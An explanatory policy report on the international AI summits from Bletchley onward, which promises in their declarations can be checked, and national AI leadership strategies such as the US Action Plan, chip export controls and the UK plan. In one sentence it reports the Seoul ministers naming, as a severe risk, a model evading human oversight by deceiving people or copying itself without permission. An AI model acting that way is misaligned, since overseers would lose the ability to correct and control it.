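# National AI Leadership Strategies and the Follow-Through of International AI Safety Summits

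## What the summits and the national strategies are

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted summits since, and Switzerland will host one in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit so far, governments have endorsed a joint declaration that is not legally binding.

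Many of the same governments also have a national AI strategy, a published plan for gaining strength in AI, with goals, policy instruments and usually funding. The instruments include public spending on data centres, trade rules for chips and visas for researchers. A government can therefore promise caution alongside other countries while running a programme to get ahead of them. Whether governments keep their summit promises under those conditions is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because people mean several things by keeping a promise.

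### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, while a narrow system does one job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also to narrow systems with similarly harmful capabilities. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it now, so a government that promised to test frontier AI has to keep testing new models.

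Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run these models. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who convened the Bletchley meeting, attributed the unusual speed of AI progress to better chips and more computing power, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments that want to lead in AI tend to start with compute. India used its summit to announce more than 20,000 graphics processors, the chips most common in AI work, on top of the 38,000 already in its national scheme.

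Summit declarations are soft law, meaning written rules or promises that no court can enforce. A government that goes back on one may still lose some trust abroad. A treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The promises that companies make at summits are also soft law, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul and four more joined later.

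An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. At the Bletchley summit, the British government launched what it called the world's first such institute, and the companies present agreed to let it test their models before release.

### The summits so far

| Summit and date | Host | Endorsements | Stated theme | Main product |
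|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
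| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Joint statement and a platform for public-interest AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | 91 countries and international organisations by March 2026 | People, Planet and Progress | New Delhi Declaration and a group of voluntary charters and platforms |
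| AI Summit, Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet held | Not yet held | Not yet held |

The Seoul summit has two endorsement figures because leaders and ministers signed separate texts on successive days, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 countries, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 61 without listing them. The figure of 58 seems safer because readers can check it against the list.

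Countries and organisations kept joining the New Delhi declaration after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 88 on 21 February, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joining over the next three days. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, also gave 91 in March. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. A fuller list from India's Ministry of External Affairs includes all three and Colombia, which would probably make 92. These totals also count the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the number of national governments is a little lower.

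Much of the increase in the column, from 28 countries to about 90, comes from differences in the guest lists, so it doesn't necessarily show rising commitment. Britain invited 28 participants besides itself to the ministers' day at Bletchley, and all of them signed. People from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and 58 countries signed.

Countries both joined and dropped off the list of signatories from one summit to the next. China endorsed the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but is missing from the ministers' text at Seoul, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces in *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the Seoul text, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The United States and the United Kingdom signed everywhere except Paris. The texts also differ in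 what they call for, so a signature at New Delhi is not equivalent to one at Bletchley.

### Who attends and who decides

The host of each summit picks the guests, the topics and the format, and drafts the document that everyone else negotiates over. The Bletchley summit was small, with about 150 government leaders, ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives. Ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second to discuss, among other things, a plan for testing models with the companies. The New Delhi summit drew more than 20 heads of state and some 60 ministers, and included a public exhibition with over 300 exhibitors.

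The summits' agendas have also varied. The British government published five objectives two months before its summit, four on frontier AI safety and one on AI for good. The French organisers added tracks on the future of work and on culture, and the Indian organisers set up seven working groups on subjects from energy use to skills. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written just before the Paris summit, credited the early meetings with securing concrete commitments from governments and industry, and observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities.

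Leaving hosts this free can help because a president or prime minister who can shape a summit has a reason to put political capital into it, and negotiators can use the resulting attention to get promises out of other governments. But it also lets the next host leave unfinished business off the agenda. At Bletchley, participants discussed requiring proof that a model is safe before anyone deploys it, and giving voluntary commitments a legal basis. They agreed to return to such ideas in Seoul and Paris, but this did not oblige the hosts of those summits to include them.

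The AI summits are not based on a treaty. On climate change, governments first agreed a UN convention, which created the secretariat that now organises the annual conferences. The AI summits started with the meetings, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes any later move to a permanent office as a "reverse" path. It proposed a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, while hosts kept control of much of the programme. Eighteen months later, in an update under the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still ran on informal rules, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They thought this limited its long-term effect on policy.

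The series also has no enforcement body or standing arrangement for checking whether commitments are kept. The programme for Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), included a session in which "a limited number of participants" were to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This is a limited check, because selected participants describe their own performance to their peers. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) records that people at a May 2026 workshop on the Geneva summit were still asking for a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines.

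Keeping the commitments non-binding probably helped at the start. Velasco and colleagues think it made governments more willing to join, which is plausible. The United States and China signed the same text at Bletchley after a few months of preparation, and a binding text would surely have taken longer and might well have lost one of them. But without binding commitments, it is also hard to tell afterwards how much a signature meant.

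### Joint caution and the race to lead

Governments have openly sought both to limit the dangers of AI and to promote the industry. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but also recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. By the Paris summit, the emphasis had shifted toward promoting the industry. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion investment initiative there, and President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private investment pledges for France. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

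The American and British governments then declined to sign the joint statement. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the British government cited the "national interest". It also complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. At least part of its stated objection was therefore that the statement was too weak, so its refusal may not have been a straightforward choice of competition over caution.

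Competition and caution are sometimes compatible. A government that builds a good testing institute learns a great deal about frontier models, which is useful to a country trying to lead, and being the first to open one is itself a claim to leadership. The two aims conflict when keeping a promise would put a country or company at a competitive disadvantage, for example if a company had to hold back a model or a government had to fund testing from its budget for chips. Keeping a promise that requires no such sacrifice is weak evidence that summits restrain anyone.

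### Three questions about follow-through

Follow-through means documented action, such as a new institution, law, budget or published policy, that carries out a promise specific enough to check. Repeating the promise in a speech or attending the next summit does not count. For example, the Bletchley participants agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and anyone can verify that it was published in January 2025. Their resolve to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" is vaguer, so it would be much harder to show that they had broken it.

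Once there is a specific promise, we can ask whether the promised thing exists, whether it changed what companies, officials or researchers do, and whether it would have happened without the summit.

The answers can differ. Suppose a government promises at a summit to found an institute that will test frontier models before release. Within a year the institute has a budget, forty engineers and access to models from two companies. The testers find a flaw in one model, and its developer delays the release by a month to fix it. The other company hands over its model and releases it on schedule. A new government then renames the institute and tells it to help ministries buy AI systems, but keeps its staff and budget.

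Whether the promised thing still exists depends on exactly how the government worded its promise. If it promised an institute, there still is one under a new name, but if it promised testing before release, it did that for a while and then stopped. Someone who checks only for a budget line will count this as a success, and someone who searches for the old name may wrongly conclude that the institute closed.

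There is less evidence about the companies' conduct. One company once did something it would not otherwise have done. It is impossible to tell from the release date alone whether the other company's model was sound or the company ignored the testers. The institute is as large as ever, but there has been no further evidence about conduct since its task changed.

How much credit the summit deserves for the institute is a separate question, and most of the evidence lies outside the institute. If the finance ministry had already included the money in the previous spring's budget, the summit gave the institute little more than publicity. The summit deserves even less credit if similar countries that never attended founded institutes at about the same time. But if the ministry had refused the money for years and released it the week before the summit, there is a strong case for crediting the summit.

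Real cases are seldom that clear-cut. The British government announced its institute the week before Bletchley and launched it on the summit's second day, so the delegates did not negotiate its creation, though ministers may well have hurried to have something to show them. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues count the British and American institutes among the summit series' early achievements. Their memo drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits, who know the series' history first-hand and also have some reason to think well of it.

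As other meetings have multiplied, it has become harder to attribute a government's AI policy to a particular summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks of that summer in which the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states, and China prepared its own world conference. A government that published a new AI policy then could have been responding to any of these meetings, or to none. The link is easier to trace when one summit sets a deadline for the next. At Seoul, governments got companies to promise to present their plans for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit, which set a date for checking whether each company had a plan.

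## What governments promised in the summit declarations

The summit declarations contain few deadlines. Most sentences use verbs such as "recognise", "affirm", "welcome" or "take note" to state a shared view or acknowledge something that already exists. Promises to act are rarer, and they often include a phrase such as "as appropriate", which lets each government decide how much to do.

### Aims and promises in each text

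The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about the risks of the most capable AI models. Its signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about systems that developers fail to control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed these risks partly to the lack of a full understanding of what the models could do. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and that each country would develop its own policies in response, including tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The only deadline is for the next meeting, in 2024. The declaration encourages companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but does not require it.

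The promises became more detailed at Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals". In an annex on safety science, they stated an ambition to develop an international network, which later linked the national institutes. The Australian government's copy of the annex also includes an intention to "report progress", though the leaders did not say to whom or how often.

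The ministers' statement of the following day has the most concrete safety content of the declarations. It describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give non-state groups meaningful help in getting chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to share evaluation datasets between their institutes, work together on guidelines for safety testing and identify thresholds for severe risk. They also made promises so broad that almost any government could claim to have kept them, such as support for AI in manufacturing and logistics and for education in AI skills.

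The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the joint text from Paris, lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work and sustainability. Much of it describes things the participants had already done. For example, a group of countries had launched a platform for public-interest AI, and a footnote names the founding members, including Kenya, Chile, Germany and France. This is the only place in the declarations where the drafters say which governments were behind an action.

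The Paris signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The commitment came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. The head of the International Energy Agency announced at the summit that it would open on 10 April, Climate Action reported.

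India's organisers built the New Delhi Declaration around seven pillars, or "chakras", ranging from skills to energy efficiency. Each pillar has at least one associated product. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources, the Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, and the Trusted AI Commons is a collection of technical tools and benchmarks. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the signatories "take note" of such products six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest they come to promising action is a sentence about working "to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They set no deadlines and didn't mention a next summit.

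### Promises that outsiders can check

The table below counts a promise as checkable if it meets two conditions. First, the signatories must undertake to bring something about, either by using a verb such as "resolve", "plan" or "commit" or by stating an ambition. Anything they only welcome or note is excluded. Second, the result must be a body or document that did not yet exist in finished form, so that an outsider could later check whether it exists. Plans to attend the next summit don't count.

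| Text | Checkable promises | With a deadline | What the signatories undertook | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1 | 0 | Support an international research network on frontier AI safety | A network with known members and output |
| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex, 2024 | 1 | 0 | Develop an international network for AI safety science | A founding document and member list |
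| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 3 | 2 | Advance the scientific report on AI safety, with the final version due before Paris; develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris; establish safety testing guidelines | The published report, proposals and guidelines |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 2 | 0 | Start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | A first session and a list of panel members |
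| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | None | Nothing to check |

The summits produced seven checkable promises in more than two years, and ministers in Seoul set both of the deadlines. Some of the entries are debatable. One could drop the Bletchley research network, because the declaration allows existing collaborations to count towards it. One could also add a network of observatories on AI and jobs from the Paris statement, although the signatories only "recognize the need" for shared knowledge that such a network could supply. Neither change would affect the number of deadlines.

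The signatories made all seven promises as a group, which the declarations call "we" or, in the Paris text, "participants". No single government is therefore responsible if the testing guidelines never appear, and none of the declarations requires signatories to publish what they did. An outsider has to look for the result of each promise and then work out who produced it and why. For example, the promise about the UN's Global Dialogue now has a result, because the UN held the first one in the summer of 2026. But governments had already made the same commitment at the UN, so little of the credit belongs to the Paris summit.

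### The Seoul plan for severe-risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which extra precautions become necessary. Suppose several governments agree that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide someone without laboratory training through making a nerve agent. Each country could then test for the same ability, and a developer whose model had it would need effective safeguards before release. If each country sets its own threshold, a developer may be able to release a model in one country that another considers too dangerous.

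The Seoul ministers wanted to identify the point at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". This meant testers would first assess what a model could do without protections, and then whether the protections were good enough. The ministers listed factors an assessment might consider, including the model's capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand deliberate attack, foreseeable misuse, and how widely people would use it.

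The ministers' statement was more cautious than the publicity. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". In the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They therefore owed a set of proposals by February 2025, but had not promised to agree on or enforce any thresholds by then.

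Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions thresholds. The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", but the only risk they said they would keep addressing was to information integrity, meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The deadline for the thresholds plan passed without the Seoul signatories explaining what had become of it. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, since the Seoul text didn't require them to publish any.

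Ministers at Seoul also expected the final edition of Bengio's scientific report before the Paris summit, and it came out on time. The report already had a chair and a public interim edition when they met, while the thresholds had neither a chair nor a draft. Thresholds were also the more awkward task, because setting one means settling disagreements that a scientific report can simply describe. A government that accepts a threshold may later have to tell a company at home to hold back a product. The ministers admitted that they needed more data on some of the risks. Some of the work passed to the companies, which had promised at Seoul to publish their own plans.

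### From catastrophic risk to access and growth

Word counts give a crude measure of how the declarations changed. "Risk", including the plural and compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi Declaration. The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text either. Its signatories wrote about "security" instead and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" as one way to achieve it. Over the same period, the declarations included more sentences on access, skills, energy and economic growth, and leaders began using the summits to announce large investments.

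The change in the declarations can easily be read as a dilution of safety. In 2023 governments thought that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 they planned to define when the danger was severe. The joint texts then became vaguer about the danger as the models became far more capable, even though nobody had announced that the earlier concern was mistaken.

But the agenda also became relevant to more countries. Few governments have a company at home that trains frontier models, so a promise to test such models requires nothing of Fiji or Bhutan and offers them little they can use. Cheaper access to AI or a collection of proven applications might help them more. The Bletchley signatories already wanted to help developing countries build their AI capacity. Outside government, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the Paris declaration's move away from a focus on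 AI safety in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, although, as their title suggests, the summit disappointed them.

Both readings have some merit, but a wider agenda doesn't explain why the safety promises had to be dropped. The Seoul ministers addressed chemical weapons, deceptive models and AI education in the same document, and the ministers of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia signed it along with those of the United States and Japan. So governments could add development aims without dropping the others, at least in a group of 27. Agreement is harder in a group of 90. The New Delhi endorsers include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar as well as the United States and Israel, and it isn't obvious what those governments could have said together about dangerous capabilities. Some of the detail was probably lost because more governments had to agree on the text.

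### Who signed and who refused

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. It had already been left out of a smaller group at Bletchley, where some leaders and companies issued a separate statement on the second day about testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as taking part, without China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meetings there, MLex (2024) noted, but China did not join the agreements. The leaders' text includes a call to "protect and promote democratic values", which Chinese officials may have found hard to accept, but the ministers' text has no such phrase, so that can't be the whole reason. Even a fully successful plan for shared thresholds would have left out one of the two leading AI powers.

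The positions were reversed at Paris, where China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The first list of signatories that the French presidency gave to the press contains 57 countries (Estonia appears twice), the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

Five months later, the British government still cited global governance and national security as its reasons for refusing to sign. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a fellow member of the House of Lords, added that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. On the day of the refusal, Downing Street had also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security'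 concerns* (2025).

Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might have more to do with "signals to both the market and trade partners" than with a major change of policy. The Paris text does not cover national security, since a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. But according to the same footnote, the earlier summits took this approach too, and Britain had signed their declarations.

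The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no formal reasons, so the best evidence is the vice president's speech. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Paris statement imposes no rules, but it contains passages on market concentration, sustainability and new UN bodies, some of which were probably unwelcome in Washington.

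A year later, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The American signature is fairly easy to understand, since the text stresses innovation, voluntary measures and national sovereignty, and drops the references to UN bodies.

Britain's signature on the New Delhi Declaration is harder to reconcile with the reasons the government gave in 2025 for refusing the Paris statement. The declaration has less on global governance than the Paris statement had, and on security it says only that a deeper understanding "remains important". If Britain refused the Paris text for being too thin, it should have refused this one too. The government's priorities may have changed, or it may not have wanted to sign in Paris without the Americans. Either way, Britain does not seem to have based its decisions on the strength of the texts.

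### China's conference and its new organisation

Governments also make joint promises about AI outside the summits. China hosts the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year, and the Paris signatories listed its 2025 edition among the events where they would follow up on their commitments. The Chinese government published a 13-point action plan on global AI governance at that conference. The plan ranged from data and energy use to technical standards and safety, and was non-binding, like the summit declarations. On the same day, 26 July 2025, the government also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the proposal as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide.

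The 2026 conference was much larger than any summit meeting of ministers. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations and more than 400,000 visitors attended, and lists two further action plans, on development and ethics, among the results. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

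China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founding members and places the organisation outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for China's state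 news agency. The organisation was still being set up.

The Shanghai organisation's aims are closer to those of the New Delhi Declaration than the Bletchley Declaration. China's foreign ministry wants it to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, and the ministry's published summary of the treaty includes no duty to test frontier models or to limit what they can do. The organisation differs from the summits mainly in being a treaty organisation with a permanent home, so it can keep a subject on its agenda for years, whereas the summit series starts again with each host. The drawback is that its permanent host, the Chinese government, is also competing to lead in AI.

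At the 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping pledged that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over the next five years. The pledge has a number, a deadline and a single government responsible for it, so anyone with access to the enrolment figures will be able to check in 2031 whether China kept it.

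## How countries plan to lead in AI, and what progress reviews find

Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places is typical of national AI strategies, whose promises are easier to check than most made at summits. Officials, auditors and outside researchers have reviewed several of these strategies and mostly found that governments were quick to publish guidance, launch funds and choose sites, but much slower to get data centres built and connected to power.

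### The instruments of a leadership strategy

Strategies that start with compute also have to deal with energy, because a data centre's electricity supply often takes longer to arrange than its chips or building. The developer applies for a grid connection, the grid operator may have to build new lines first, and local authorities have to approve the site. A government can buy computers itself and lend time on them to universities and start-ups. It can also offer public land, speed up environmental reviews or move data centres up the queue for power, which costs taxpayers less but leaves companies to decide whether anything gets built.

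Research funding pays for laboratories, scholarships and datasets that no single group could afford. Governments also use training, subsidies and public purchasing to encourage hospitals, ministries and small firms to adopt AI. This approach suits the many countries without a frontier developer. Most plans also include visas and recruitment schemes for researchers.

Export controls are meant to hold back a rival. The American government can require a licence to ship listed chips to a given country, and it applies this rule to many chips made abroad with American technology. The controls reduce American companies' sales and give the rival a reason to develop its own chips. Export promotion means helping companies sell chips, models and whole data centres abroad, often with public loans or insurance, so that other countries come to depend on them. A government can do both by promoting sales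 to friendly countries while restricting sales to rivals, but a rival may still be able to use chips sold to a friendly country.

Governments also disagree about regulation. Those that prefer light rules expect companies to build faster, while those that prefer heavier ones hope that people will use AI more if they trust it. A large market such as the EU can also get foreign companies to follow its rules.

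### The United States

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and groups its recommendations into innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It sets no headline target for computing power, electricity or adoption, so reviewers have had to go through the recommendations one by one.

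The most detailed review is *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations, while GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts "more than 90" policy actions. The auditors found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven recommendations and partly carried out 54, with nine more in progress. They could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Officials had expected to deliver the plan in six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

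About two-thirds of the recommendations have seen some progress, but the standard for progress was fairly low. To count as complete, a recommendation needed only a public administrative output, such as a guidance document. Most of the evidence for the partial scores is requests for information, calls for funding bids, task forces and similar steps.

Federal agencies have acted on infrastructure, but the auditors found no completed data centre, no delivered megawatts and no measurable cut in waiting times that they could attribute to the plan. An executive order told agencies to speed up permits, and two projects, in Richmond and Ohio, entered a federal fast-track scheme. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for data centres and offered about $1.9 billion for upgrades to power lines. The choice of sites was only partly due to the plan, because the department had identified 16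 candidates in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. The federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

The export programme had reached a similar stage. The Commerce Department received 78 applications from companies that wanted federal backing to sell American AI abroad. By the audit's cut-off date, it had not named any priority packages, and the auditors found no public financing commitment for one. Diplomacy moved faster, and in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure.

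Research access is one of the better results. The National AI Research Resource, through which agencies and companies donate computing time and other resources, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The plan also called for a financial market in computing power, where a start-up could buy capacity months ahead at a fixed price. The government hasn't created one, although Nvidia and six financial institutions have signed preliminary agreements on private financing for compute.

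The administration also wants lighter regulation, and in December 2025 the president ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set up a task force for this in January. In late April, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that other agencies had still not completed or announced three steps due on 11 March, including Federal Trade Commission guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI.

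The Wilson Center blames the lack of finished infrastructure on how hard it has become to build anything large in America, rather than on the administration. That seems fair for power lines, which take years to build. It is less convincing for the export packages, which the Commerce Department and other agencies could have chosen without building anything.

### American controls on chips for China

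The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules have become tighter over the long term, with some loosening along the way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 officials began reviewing licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States and independent testing there, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

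Chinese companies could also get computing power without importing chips. A company in Shanghai that wants to train a model on Nvidia chips it can't buy at home could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy them. Or it could rent time on a Malaysian operator's chips, send its data over the internet and get the trained model back.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, dealt with subsidiaries first. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell to overseas units of Chinese-headquartered firms. It maintained that this had been the law since 2023. According to Quartz (2026), the opening for these sales had emerged after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. If so, the government created the confusion by dropping one rule without clarifying which older ones still applied.

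The rule on renting followed on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing controls. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to Macau. The bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau itself, with writing the rule.

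Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this figure for each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. A data centre would cross the threshold by making about 760 H100s available to such customers. Frontier developers train on many times that number, so the rule should cover any serious training run. The rule adds linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two buildings that it runs as one system.

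Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. It formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese developers will lose. The loss will depend largely on whether suppliers can find out who their customers' customers are.

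### The United Kingdom

In 2021 Boris Johnson's government published a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman consider British leverage limited, because the country lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight.

In January 2025, Keir Starmer's government adopted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The entrepreneur Matt Clifford led the work on the plan, which has 50 recommendations. In its official response, the government accepted the goal of expanding the UK's sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030.

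A year later, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that the department had met 38 of the 50 actions. The department assessed its own progress, although it also keeps a dashboard that outsiders can inspect. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

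Some of the actions counted as met have led to real change. National Health Service hospitals now use AI on a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Other actions count as met before they reach that stage. The government designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power, but the same report lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

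Public AI computing capacity in the UK rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, according to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a summary of the year's statistics. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, a twentyfold expansion that is measured from the 2025 figure and so excludes the earlier tenfold rise. In 2025 the country had 5% of the capacity it wants by 2030.

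Electricity may be the main obstacle to the UK's other AI plans. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that the machine might not have enough power until that decade. In October John Healey, the chancellor, promised faster grid connections for data centres while projects were stalling in the planning system (Koopman, *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, 2026). A House of Lords committee has since opened an inquiry into whether the country can build enough computing infrastructure for its AI ambitions (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

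The investment totals are weaker evidence than they look. DSIT credits the Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment. When the government announced the zone in north-east England, it gave a figure of up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked about this figure in a freedom of information request. The department replied that it was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so no company had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the announcement. EuropeanPowell advised on the campaign group's report and has long criticised such zones, but the evidence about the £20 billion comes from the department itself.

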